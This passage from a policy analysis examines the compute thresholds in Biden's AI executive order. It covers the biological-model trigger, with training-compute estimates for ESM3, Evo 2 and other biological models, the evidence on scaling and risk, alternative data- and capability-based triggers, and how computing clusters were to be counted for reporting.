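Both findings can be correct. A single exponential curve gives an average growth rate, so it can hide a change of pace. If compute grew twentyfold each year for three years and then fourfold each year for another three, the average would be about ninefold a year, close to Epoch AI's result. The samples also differ, because the first survey removed the smallest models before fitting its curve and the second added hundreds of models, many of which were probably small or specialised.

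Growth in the largest models also appears to have slowed since 2023. The largest model with a well-documented figure, Evo 2 from early 2025, took 2.25 × 10^24 operations. That is less than four times xTrimoPGLM's 6 × 10^23, or a little more than a doubling each year. At ninefold annual growth from xTrimoPGLM, the largest biological model would have passed the general trigger of 10^26 around the end of 2025.

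### Why developers may have slowed down

One possible reason is that larger protein models stopped improving much at their basic training task. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) describes training a model of only 35 million parameters on a single pass through 20 million protein sequences, which took an hour on one H100. The researchers measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely amino acids the model is choosing between at each position. A model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 20, and a perfect model scores 1.

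| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on unfamiliar proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Small test model | 35 million | 11.43 |
| ESM2 | 15 billion | 10.98 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 10.81 |

xTrimoPGLM used several hundred thousand times as much compute as the small model and was only slightly better. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers tested the small model on a different set of proteins from the one Chen and colleagues had used for the two large ones. But the difference in compute is so large that the small improvement is still striking.

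Perplexity doesn't capture everything a larger model can do. Chen and colleagues compared xTrimoPGLM with earlier methods on 18 practical tasks, such as predicting a protein's stability or which parts of it bind to metals, and xTrimoPGLM did better on 15. Larger models had a clear advantage on the harder tasks and a much smaller one on the easier tasks. Across tasks, each tenfold increase in compute improved results by about the same amount. On 12% of tasks, more training seemed to make the results worse.

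The rising cost of each gain would give a developer a good reason to slow down even if larger models keep improving. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 operations adds perhaps $130,000 in chip rental, while going from 10^24 to 10^25 adds about $13 million for a similar gain. Developers may have preferred to spend the money on better data or laboratory tests.

A data shortage is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown up to 2023. Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of protein sequences was nearly ten times larger than the datasets used in the largest training runs. Data could become a limit later, because the databases grow much more slowly than compute did. GenBank, a large DNA database, grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023, and the protein database MGnify by 20%. If compute grows ninefold in a year and data by a third, most of the extra compute has to go into larger models or repeated passes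 through the same sequences.

The cause affects how well the threshold would have worked over time. If developers were only temporarily short of money, the number of models above 10^23 operations could have risen quickly once funding returned. If larger models bring little benefit, the number might have stayed small for years, and developers might have built better models below the threshold.

### Models above and just below the line

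The table lists the best-documented large models, with compute either taken from the developers' figures or estimated with the rule of thumb. It is not complete, since companies can train models without publishing them.

| Model | Year | Developer | Operations | Multiple of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 (15 billion parameters) | 2022 | Meta | 4–9 × 10^22 | 0.4–0.9 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
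| Evo | 2024 | Arc Institute and partners | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 7B | 2025 | Arc Institute and partners | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 |
| Evo 2 40B | 2025 | Arc Institute and partners | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 |

Sources disagree about how many operations were used to train ESM2. Chen and colleagues write that it processed 1 trillion tokens, which would mean 9 × 10^22 operations for the 15-billion-parameter version. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* says that ESM3 used roughly 25 times as many operations as ESM2, which implies about 4 × 10^22 for ESM2. Both estimates are below the 10^23 threshold, though the first is close to it.

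EvolutionaryScale's announcement of ESM3 puts its training compute at over 10^24 operations. This figure is more reliable than a quick calculation from the size of the dataset. The company's website lists 771 billion "unique tokens" of training data, and multiplying this by 98 billion parameters and by six gives only 4.5 × 10^23 operations, less than half the stated total. The model probably saw each token more than once, and about 2.4 passes through the data would account for the difference. Estimating compute from dataset size alone could therefore put a model below a threshold that it actually exceeds.

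Brixi, Durrant and colleagues give the figures for Evo and Evo 2 in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, so its training data was almost certainly primarily biological. The larger version has 40.3 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA. According to NVIDIA, its developers used 2,048 H100s. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, these chips would have passed the biological threshold in about a day and a half and finished the run in about a month.

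Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* calls this by far the most compute ever used for an AI model in biology, about twice as much as for ESM3 and 150 times as much as for AlphaFold. If the last comparison is roughly right, AlphaFold, the best-known AI system in biology, used about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, well below the 10^23 threshold.

Evo 2 is still small next to leading language models. Brixi and colleagues list Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, at 3.64 × 10^25 operations, sixteen times as many as Evo 2. Even OLMo 2, a fairly modest language model with 13 billion parameters, used more than four times as many operations as the biological trigger. None of the biological models in the table comes close to the general trigger, so without a separate threshold for biology, their developers would not have had to report any of them on the basis of compute.

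Whether the smaller version of Evo 2 crosses the threshold depends on how its operations are counted. Its developers call it a 7-billion-parameter model, but it has 6.5 billion. It was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so the exact parameter count gives 9.4 × 10^22 operations, 6% below the threshold, while the rounded count gives 1.01 × 10^23, just above it. Brixi and colleagues also note that their estimates do not account for context length, the amount of text or DNA that a model considers at once. Longer contexts take extra operations, and they trained Evo 2 on stretches of up to a million letters, so the true total could well be above 10^23. The order had no counting rule, so a company in this position could have defended a total on either side of the threshold.

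The same problem affects the original Evo. The rule of thumb gives 1.3 × 10^22 operations, but *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that training took two weeks on 64 chips and two more on 128, or about 64,500 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, that would be 3 × 10^22 operations on A100s or 9 × 10^22 on H100s. The real figure is probably lower, because models with unusual designs often use chips less efficiently. Still, two reasonable methods can give results several times apart.

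Developers have continued to release large biological models since Evo 2. On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced a group of open protein models, including the structure predictor ESMFold2, which it said could design proteins that bind to chosen targets in laboratory tests. It is uncertain whether training these models took more than 10^23 operations. A successor to ESM3 of similar size would be well above that threshold, but structure predictors can be much smaller.

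### Whether ESM3's developer informed the government

ESM3 is the clearest example of an American company training a biological model above the threshold while Biden's order was in force. EvolutionaryScale announced the model in June 2024, seven months before Trump revoked the order, and publicly reported that training it took ten times as many operations as the threshold.

The press has reported that EvolutionaryScale informed the US government about the model. The company does not confirm this in its announcement. It promises to work with "stakeholders in government, policy, and civil society to keep them informed" and to evaluate the risks of its models before releasing them, but mentions neither the executive order nor a report to the Commerce Department. The promise makes some contact with officials plausible, but it is not evidence of a formal report under section 4.2.

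Confirmation that EvolutionaryScale notified officials about ESM3 would not show whether the company thought it was required to. It could have concluded that the model's mixed training data put ESM3 outside the reporting requirement, and still told them voluntarily.

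## Whether biology needed a lower threshold than general models

Companies had to report a biological model at a thousandth of the compute at which they had to report any other model, and Biden's officials never said why. Other people have since supplied parts of a justification. Put together, their points make an argument with four premises:

1. A model trained only on biological sequences can become dangerously good at biology with far less compute than a general model needs.
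2. The more compute a developer uses to train a biological model, the more dangerous its abilities tend to be.
3. The general trigger of 10^26 operations would have missed these models for years.
4. A report costs a developer little compared with the harm it might help to prevent.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that small models trained on biological or chemical data may pose significant risks, and suggests that governments could set separate thresholds for them. Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*.

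The evidence linking compute to danger is weaker. Epoch AI's 2024 survey said that protein language models had "benefited greatly" from more parameters and compute, but this claim was about general performance. The last two premises are reconstructions. The one about the general trigger follows from published compute figures, and the one about costs applies a common argument for compute thresholds to biology.

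The usual worry about chatbots is that they might help a novice do something dangerous that experts can already do, whereas a biological tool might help experts do something new. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, made this point in comments to NIST on the order, writing that biological design tools could raise the "ceiling" of harm. John Halstead, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, makes a similar distinction in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. He adds that most biological tools present limited risks and that novices are unlikely to use them successfully.

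### How little compute a specialised model needs

AlphaFold is the best-known example of a capable specialised model trained with little compute. Training GPT-4 took more than a thousand times as many operations as training AlphaFold.

However, predicting a protein's structure harms nobody, so AlphaFold supports only half of the premise. MegaSyn, a model that designs molecules for new drugs, comes closer to supporting the other half. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that when researchers repurposed it to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These candidates were only predicted to be toxic, and the biological trigger would not have covered MegaSyn, because it designs small molecules and does not learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences.

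For biological models in general, the most thorough assessment came from a study that Biden requested in the same order. As CSET explained at the time, he told the Department of Defense to have the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examine how AI affects biological risk. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed three harmful uses:

- Designing toxins and other single molecules: existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local.
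- Making an existing pathogen more virulent: existing tools might model a few relevant features, but the data were insufficient and the biology was too complex for much more.
- Designing a new virus from scratch: no existing tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could teach a model to do it.

The committee found that biological models were dangerously skilled at the simplest design problem but had little skill at the problems that could lead to an epidemic. By then, xTrimoPGLM and ESM3 were both well above the biological threshold of 10^23 operations, so exceeding it was evidently not enough to give a model the ability that worried people most.

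It is also unclear why the biological threshold should be a thousand times lower than the general one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundred times less compute than general models. A hundredfold gap would put the biological threshold at 10^24 operations. ESM3 and the larger Evo 2 model would still be above it, but xTrimoPGLM would not.

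The premise that dangerous skill takes very little compute is meant to justify the threshold, but it also implies that 10^23 operations is too high. A laboratory might train a 1-billion-parameter model on 5 million enzymes of 200 amino acids each, going through them ten times. That is 10 billion tokens and 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. At $140,000 for 10^23 operations, the chip time would cost under $100.

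A model this small may be excellent at its one task. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost every computational biology laboratory in the country. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that some fields may need so little compute that a threshold is not practical. A threshold at 10^23 makes sense only if the most dangerous abilities appear in the largest biological models.

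### Whether more compute makes a biological model more dangerous

Heim and Koessler argue that whether a compute threshold suits any specialised field depends mainly on whether risk rises with training compute in that field. They found too little research to say whether it does in biology.

Existing studies measure how well models handle proteins in general. From the small test model in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* to xTrimoPGLM, perplexity fell by only about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the trend is constant across that range, a model at the biological threshold would have a perplexity only about 0.1 lower than one trained with a tenth as much compute.

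Tests on practical tasks are more favourable to large models, and xTrimoPGLM also showed strong potential for generating new proteins with valid structures, according to Epoch AI's 2024 survey. But Chen and colleagues found steady gains across tasks, which give no reason to set the threshold at 10^23 rather than 10^22 or 10^24.

A supporter of the threshold could reply that a dangerous ability might appear suddenly, as has happened in general models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps result from how the tests are scored, since a nearly right answer gets no credit. The same could be true of biology, where a protein that almost works may be useless. A smooth trend in perplexity therefore does not rule out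 a sudden gain in some practical skill, but the article has no biological example of one.

None of these studies measured dangerous skill. A model that better predicts which parts of a protein bind to metals is not necessarily more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Epoch AI's 2024 survey concentrated on training compute, but its later and much larger count, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, gives compute less attention. Epoch AI argues there that data availability and quality seem to limit progress in biology more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

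The best evidence that compute is a poor guide comes from an attempt to rate the tools directly. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an index produced by RAND and CLTR. The researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced biological tools for dangerous capabilities and potential misuse. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning the tool warrants individual review.

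The biological trigger would probably have missed most of the 13 tools rated "Red", which experts considered the most worrying. After ESM3's release, Halstead counted only three publicly known models above 10^23 operations, including Galactica, which was trained mostly on text. The larger Evo 2 brought the total to four. Even if RAND and CLTR had rated all four "Red", the other nine tools would have been below the trigger, unless the index included large models that Halstead had missed.

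The index rates tools from descriptions of what they can do, and its ratings do not show that anyone has misused a tool or could easily do so. But compute thresholds rest on no better evidence of actual harm, and the index's ratings at least reflect what each tool is for.

### What a model learns from

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do if their developers chose different training data. The Arc Institute left certain viruses out of Evo's training data, so Evo cannot generate genomes of viruses that could threaten people, according to The New York Times (2026). EvolutionaryScale also removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data for the openly released version of ESM3.

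Removing the data that the Arc Institute left out hardly changes the number of operations, because a developer can spend the same compute on other sequences. A company could therefore have removed that data, the most effective precaution available to it, and still have had to report its model. Another company could have trained a smaller model on the same data without having to report it.

Other people can get around the precaution by fine-tuning a published model on the missing data, as some did with Evo. Epoch AI warns that a model with a stated safeguard may therefore still be usable for harm. Such fine-tuning would rarely exceed 10^23 operations.

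Fine-tuning is common in biology. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's newer database (253 of 1,196) are adaptations of an existing model. ESM-2 has 58 adaptations, far more than any other model. It was below the biological threshold, so neither ESM-2 nor a typical adaptation of it would have led to a report.

### The bacteriophage designs

Work at the Arc Institute soon qualified the National Academies' conclusion that no tool could design a virus from scratch. Researchers there used Evo to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They released the result in 2025 and published it in *Science* in August 2026. According to The New York Times, 16 of the designs produced working viruses, the first new viruses that scientists had created with AI.

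The designs are no threat to people, since they all resemble a natural virus that infects only bacteria. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at the University of Oxford, told the newspaper that they were not radically new and relied on the same biology as their natural relatives. The result is therefore a narrower achievement than designing a virus that could cause an epidemic, which is what the National Academies had in mind. But it shows that a model trained on DNA can write a complete working genome, at least for a very small and well-studied virus.

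It is unclear whether training the model took more than 10^23 operations. The New York Times calls it Evo and says it was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. That figure matches the larger Evo 2, which was far above the threshold. However, the figure may describe the Evo 2 project as a whole, and both the smaller Evo 2 and the original Evo were below the threshold by the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute.

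If the researchers used the larger model, their result is some evidence that biological models gain important new abilities when trained with more than 10^23 operations. If they used a smaller one, the first AI-designed viruses came from a model below the threshold. Neither case would settle the question, because a single success doesn't show whether a model trained with a tenth of the compute could have done the same.

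### How long the general trigger would have missed biological models

The claim about the general trigger is the easiest to check, and the evidence supports it well. When Biden signed the order, ESM2's training compute was 1,100 to 2,500 times smaller than the general trigger of 10^26 operations. Even if American developers had increased training compute ninefold each year, they would have needed a little over three years to reach the trigger.

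Growth in training compute has since slowed, so biological models will take longer to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations. The larger Evo 2, released in early 2025, used one forty-fourth of that amount. If the compute used for the largest biological models keeps slightly more than doubling each year, it will reach the threshold around 2030. According to Epoch AI's newer report, the largest biological training runs still use two orders of magnitude less compute than those of leading general models.

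The government could have lowered the general threshold to 10^23 operations, which would have covered these models without singling out biology. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models of all kinds that had passed that level, up from two in 2017. Most were ordinary language models, and the article argues that small general models had not yet posed extreme risks. The separate threshold for biology added only a few models to the government's list, rather than hundreds.

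This is a good reason for a separate threshold if the government wanted to hear about large biological models at all, but it does not show that those models were dangerous.

### What a report would have cost and achieved

A developer that knows its compute, security measures and test results can presumably report them at modest cost. If ten companies a year each spent $100,000 on a report, and a serious pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the reports would need to lower the annual chance of such a pandemic by one in a million to be worth their total cost of $1 million. Both costs are assumptions, but the pandemic figure could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion much.

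The small burden of reporting supports a lower threshold only if someone uses the reports to reduce the risk, and section 4.2(a) gave the government no power to act on them. Officials could still have used the information to advise a developer, study a model before release or decide whether the country needed stronger rules, but they could also have done nothing.

Advance notice was potentially more useful for biological models than for chatbots. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a filter when it discovers a problem, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back. Halstead notes that users can generally remove safeguards from such a model easily and cheaply. Officials who want to suggest leaving out some training data have to do so before training starts.

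Halstead also describes a danger in testing that the argument omits. Chatbot tests mostly check whether the model will reveal dangerous information that experts already have, while testing a biological design tool might mean finding out whether it can produce dangerous information that nobody has. Confirming the result could require a risky experiment. Companies had to report only tests they had already run, so the reporting duty did not force anyone to run such tests. But if officials had treated reports without test results as inadequate, they could have encouraged tests that were riskier than leaving the model untested.

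The order's reporting requirement for models also covered only companies, while universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI. Companies account for a much larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, and large training runs are expensive, so limiting the requirement to companies made more sense at a threshold of 10^23 operations than it would have at 10^20. It still left out foreign developers beyond the reach of American law, and possibly non-profit organisations such as the Arc Institute.

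Epoch AI's two surveys differ on how open biological models are. The 2024 survey found that developers had made the code and weights of the vast majority of its biological sequence models freely available. In the newer database, only about 23% of models have open weights, although 58% have open code for running the model. Much of the difference is probably because the 2024 survey concentrated on prominent models, while the newer database includes many obscure ones from academic papers. Only 3.8% of the models in the newer database are available solely through an online interface controlled by the developer.

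Few biological models have safeguards. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found them in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. Epoch AI's newer count gives the following figures:

| | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| Leading general language models | 95% |
| All other biological models | 1.4% |

In the same count, Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for 2.5% of all models. It counted any safeguard a developer had described, without judging whether it worked, so the share with an effective safeguard is probably lower.

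A model that predicts whether a drug dissolves in water may not need a safeguard, so the 1.4% figure would be a problem mainly if it also held for the tools that RAND and CLTR rated "Red". Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards, which suggests that the figure does not hold for them. A reporting duty could have helped by requiring developers of large models to describe their precautions or state that they had taken none.

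### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. They therefore argue that governments should use compute only as an initial filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Better but slower methods, such as tests of the model's abilities, should in their view then determine what precautions the developer has to take.

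They were responding partly to Sara Hooker, a researcher who had questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They thought she had overlooked the purpose of a threshold. The order largely fits their description, since passing a threshold triggered only a reporting requirement.

Their defence was written with general models in mind, and only part of it applies to biology. Compute is as practical a measure for a protein model as for a chatbot, because a developer can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it afterwards.

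Another advantage of a threshold at 10^26 operations is that it affects only rich companies, which can afford to comply. A threshold of 10^23 largely loses this advantage, because a research grant could pay for a run of that size. Heim and Koessler warn that a threshold in a specialised field may become unworkable if too many developers can exceed it. Few biological developers had done so by 2025, but cheaper chips would bring more of them above the threshold each year without making their models more dangerous.

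Heim and Koessler also separate two kinds of biological model that the order treated alike. Tools such as AlphaFold 2 perform one specialised task, and the quality of their data matters much more than it does for general models. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit these tools. Models such as ESM3 learn from large numbers of sequences and have many uses, which makes them more like language models. Heim and Koessler think a threshold "could make sense" for these models, but say research on scaling is similarly scarce. They say they are uncertain about biology and offer only initial thoughts.

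The filter defence is convincing when a filter picks out a harmless model, since the result is an unnecessary report for the developer to write and an official to read. It is weak when a filter misses a dangerous model, because nobody then takes the closer look that was supposed to correct the filter's mistakes. Heim and Koessler expect other rules to deal with some dangerous models that use little compute, but in biology those rules mostly did not exist. Halstead noted that no American regulation required developers of biological tools to assess the tools' risks.

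A biological threshold could still have worked as a filter for large, versatile models like ESM3, where a sudden new ability would be hardest to predict, but not for biological AI as a whole.

### Triggers based on data or tested capability

The main alternatives to compute are a model's training data, published evidence of its capabilities, and direct tests. Each becomes available at a different time.

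| Trigger | Earliest use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Weak link to dangerous abilities |
| Training data | Before training | Officials must decide which data count and check what a developer used |
| Published evidence | After publication | The model may already be available to everyone |
| Capability tests | After some training | Few standard tests exist, and some would be dangerous |

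A trigger based on biological data has the strongest scientific support. The National Academies call such data the "leading indicators" of new AI abilities, because developers cannot train a model to do something until someone has collected suitable data. AlphaFold, for example, depended on a public database of about 200,000 experimentally determined protein structures.

The National Academies recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute turn this into an "if-then" strategy. Officials would watch for certain kinds of data and models, each of which would trigger a specific check. For instance, if researchers found clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, officials would start assessing whether models could predict or design those traits. Officials would monitor the whole field and would not depend on companies to report their own models.

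A reporting duty could use the same idea. The government could list sensitive datasets and require a report from anyone who trains a model on them, perhaps above a low compute minimum that exempts student projects. As a rough guide to the burden, 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data in Epoch AI's newer database used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Many of these models probably have peaceful purposes such as tracking variants, but 38 reports would be manageable. A large model trained on plant proteins would not need to be reported.

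Such a list would be harder to enforce than a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that it may be technically difficult to verify how much biological data a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chip-hours it sold but normally has no reason to know what its customers' files contain. The government would also have to keep the list current, and publishing it would reveal which data the government considers most dangerous. Controlling access to the data avoids some of these problems, because the owner of a database can check who is requesting it. A RAND report in August 2026 recommended protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

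Capability is closest to what the government wanted to know. Halstead proposes that governments start with published research, listing dangerous abilities and checking which existing tools appear to have them. This is safer than testing because it doesn't produce new dangerous information, though he thinks the results should stay confidential. RAND is developing an observatory that would do something similar continuously, with automated searches for new tools and expert review of the most concerning ones. RAND also plans a calculator that developers could use to assess their own models.

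Reviews like these cannot replace advance reporting, since they depend on what developers have already published, but they could help officials choose better triggers for it. If most tools rated "Red" turned out to use one type of data or perform one type of task, officials could require reporting for models that do the same.

Another problem with direct tests is that very few exist for biological models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that specialised models lack "some basic measurements", and notes that for general models researchers have built several biological tests and run a randomised trial with novices. Even a good test can prove only that a model has an ability, because a model that fails may do better after fine-tuning or in more skilled hands.

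Heim and Koessler recommend using compute and capability together for general models, but for biology a combination of compute and data looks more promising. The compute threshold would identify large models whose abilities are hard to predict, and a list of sensitive data would identify small models with a worrying specialisation. A developer can check both before training. The order's biological threshold considered only whether most of the training data was biological, which does little to distinguish models trained on pathogen data from those trained on plant data.

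### General models that use biological tools

General models can increasingly operate biological models on a person's behalf, but in the argument for a separate trigger, the person uses the biological model directly. Halstead described how a general model could turn a plain-language request into the right inputs for a biological tool and then explain the results, although he thought general models were not yet mature enough to let a novice do dangerous work this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) counts "components of increasingly automated biological workflows" among biological tools.

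Harvard's Belfer Center says the risk comes from combining advanced AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing. If so, a threshold applied to each model separately can miss the danger even if the number is well chosen. Developers would have had to report a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations whether or not it used biological tools, but not any small tools it relied on.

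A control on manufacturing works regardless of which model someone has used. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, so both Halstead and the National Academies regard screening orders for synthetic DNA as an important safeguard. Halstead wants the government to make screening mandatory and expects it will need to improve as design tools do. Biden's order required screening for federally funded research, separately from the reporting triggers.

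Developers of leading general models have adopted biological safeguards without a compute threshold for biology. Epoch AI found that the developers of models such as GPT-5.2 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) documented both risk assessments and pre-release tests for dangerous biological abilities. Most leading general models also filter requests or answers during use. These filters can stop a user from running a biological tool through a chatbot, but they don't affect someone who downloads the tool and runs it without the chatbot.

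## Which computing clusters had to be reported

Under section 4.2(b)(ii), a computing cluster had to be reported, whatever its owner used it for, if its machines were in a single datacenter, were "transitively" connected at over 100 Gbit/s, and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order's text in the Federal Register does not define "datacenter" or "transitively", so owners had to decide which machines made up a cluster before they could compare its capacity with the threshold.

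### Machines in a single datacenter

"Datacenter" can mean one building or a campus of several. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, similarly had to decide which chips to count as one supercomputer when they compiled a dataset of about 500. They considered grouping the chips in one building, on one campus, within a fixed distance such as two or five miles, or at any distance as long as the whole system could train a large model. They chose the campus because fast links can join chips in neighbouring buildings.

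Whether "datacenter" meant a building or a campus could decide whether an owner had to report. If a company had two adjacent buildings, each with 60% of the reportable capacity, and a fast network between them, it would have to report a cluster only under the campus reading. That reading makes more sense for a rule about training, since a developer could use both buildings for the same run. But a company that preferred not to report could have argued that the word "single" limited the definition to one building.

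The order covered a cluster that "has" a qualifying set of machines, so the whole cluster did not need to qualify. A company with machines in two cities had to report if those in one city reached 10^20 operations per second by themselves.

### What "transitively connected" means

Machines are transitively connected if data can travel between them over fast links, either directly or through other machines. Suppose one 400 Gbit/s cable joins machine A to machine B, another joins B to machine C, and no cable joins A to C. Data can still get from A to C through B, so all three belong to the same set. If the cable between B and C carried only 10 Gbit/s, A and B would form a set without C.

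Without the word "transitively", an owner could have argued that the condition required a direct cable between every pair of machines. Large clusters instead connect machines through switches, devices that pass data from one machine to another. A cluster of 100,000 chips in servers of eight has 12,500 servers, so connecting every pair directly would take about 78 million cables.

The test is based on the speed of each link, regardless of how many machines share it. Two halls with 6,000 servers each could have excellent internal networks but only a single 400 Gbit/s cable between them. They would count as one cluster, although thousands of servers would have to share that cable and could hardly train a model together.

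### Why the links had to be fast

Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data. In one common method, each group of chips works on a different batch of training data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their results, and every group needs the combined result before it can start the next step.

One set of changes to a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending it once takes 11 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Over 100,000 training steps, the transfers would take 13 days on the faster link and three and a half years on the slower one. Developers reduce these delays by spreading the data over many links and sending it while the chips are calculating, but a slow network still leaves expensive chips idle.

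Web servers have no such need, because each one handles requests from its own visitors and rarely has to send the others anything close to 140 gigabytes. The networking condition was therefore a reasonable way to separate a training cluster from many unrelated machines in the same building.

The order did not specify where to measure the 100 Gbit/s. A server with eight network cards of exactly 100 Gbit/s has 800 Gbit/s in total, but none of its links is "over" 100. Newer hardware has made the question mostly irrelevant. NVIDIA's GB300 system, for example, has 800 Gbit/s of network connectivity per chip.

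An owner could have avoided having to report a cluster by keeping its network slow. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the dataset by Pilz and colleagues, notes that some clusters lack the networking for the most demanding AI work. But Pilz and colleagues report that replacing an inadequate network usually costs only 10% to 20% as much as the whole cluster, so a cluster could have become reportable without its owner buying more AI chips.

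### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

An owner can calculate a cluster's theoretical maximum by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed in the manufacturer's datasheet. This requires no testing, so the owner can do it before the chips arrive. But two clusters with the same theoretical maximum may train models at very different speeds. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X chip was less useful for large-scale training than NVIDIA's H100, despite its higher theoretical speed, because the MI300X had worse software.

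A bigger problem is that each chip has several top speeds, partly because its speed depends on the number format, which sets how many binary digits, or bits, represent each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact, like rounding pi to 3.1 instead of 3.1416. According to NVIDIA (2022), the H100's 8-bit format needs half the storage of a 16-bit format and doubles the chip's speed. The H100 can also switch between the two formats from one layer of a model to the next, so a training run may use both.

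Sparsity is the other reason. If enough of a model's weights are zero, in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. NVIDIA still counts the skipped operations, which doubles the advertised speed. Models seldom have enough zeros in that pattern during training, so developers rarely get the speedup then.

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS (10^12 operations per second) in 16-bit formats and 3,958 in 8-bit formats. According to a footnote in a copy of NVIDIA's datasheet, these speeds include sparsity and are half as high without it. For Rubin, a newer chip now entering full production, NVIDIA gives training speeds without sparsity in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The table shows how many chips would reach the reporting threshold at each of these speeds.

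| Chip | Format | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit, dense | 9.9 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit, dense | 2.0 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| H100 | 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | 25,300 |
| Rubin | 16-bit, dense | 4.0 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| Rubin | 8-bit, dense | 1.75 × 10^16 | 5,700 |
| Rubin | 4-bit, dense | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2,900 |

A company with 60,000 H100s would have been above the reporting threshold at dense 8-bit precision and well below it at dense 16-bit. The order does not mention number formats or sparsity. In the week of the signing, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics wrote that the precision was unclear, but that the White House most likely meant 16-bit because AI companies usually report their performance that way.

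The order's wording fits dense 8-bit speeds better. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest speed a cluster can reach, while "for training AI" excludes speeds of little use in training, such as sparse ones. NVIDIA was already advertising the H100's 8-bit format for training when Biden signed the order. On this reading, the reporting threshold was about 50,000 H100s.

An owner could still have defended a 16-bit figure in 2023. Pilz and colleagues were unsure when 8-bit training became widespread, because developers usually do not disclose their number formats. They based most of their analysis on 16-bit speeds, and 92% of the systems they studied support 16-bit formats.

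NVIDIA lists a 4-bit speed for training Rubin, so by the same argument the theoretical maximum of a Rubin cluster would be its 4-bit speed. About 2,900 chips would then be enough to reach the threshold. They would fill about 40 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks and need about 7 megawatts, based on NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips. A cluster of 50,500 H100s needs around 76 megawatts, judging by the power use that Pilz and colleagues estimate for a larger one. A threshold fixed in operations per second therefore covers a much smaller installation with each new chip, partly because of the number format in which the manufacturer states the speed.

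### The changes BIS proposed in 2024

In September 2024, BIS proposed a new definition of a reportable cluster in a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that never took effect. BIS asked for comments on the new conditions but did not explain them in the notice.

| | Order (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Single datacenter | No condition | Wider |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Narrower |
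| Capacity | "of 10^20" | "greater than 10^20" | Hardly any |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | "without sparsity" | Narrower if owners would have included it |
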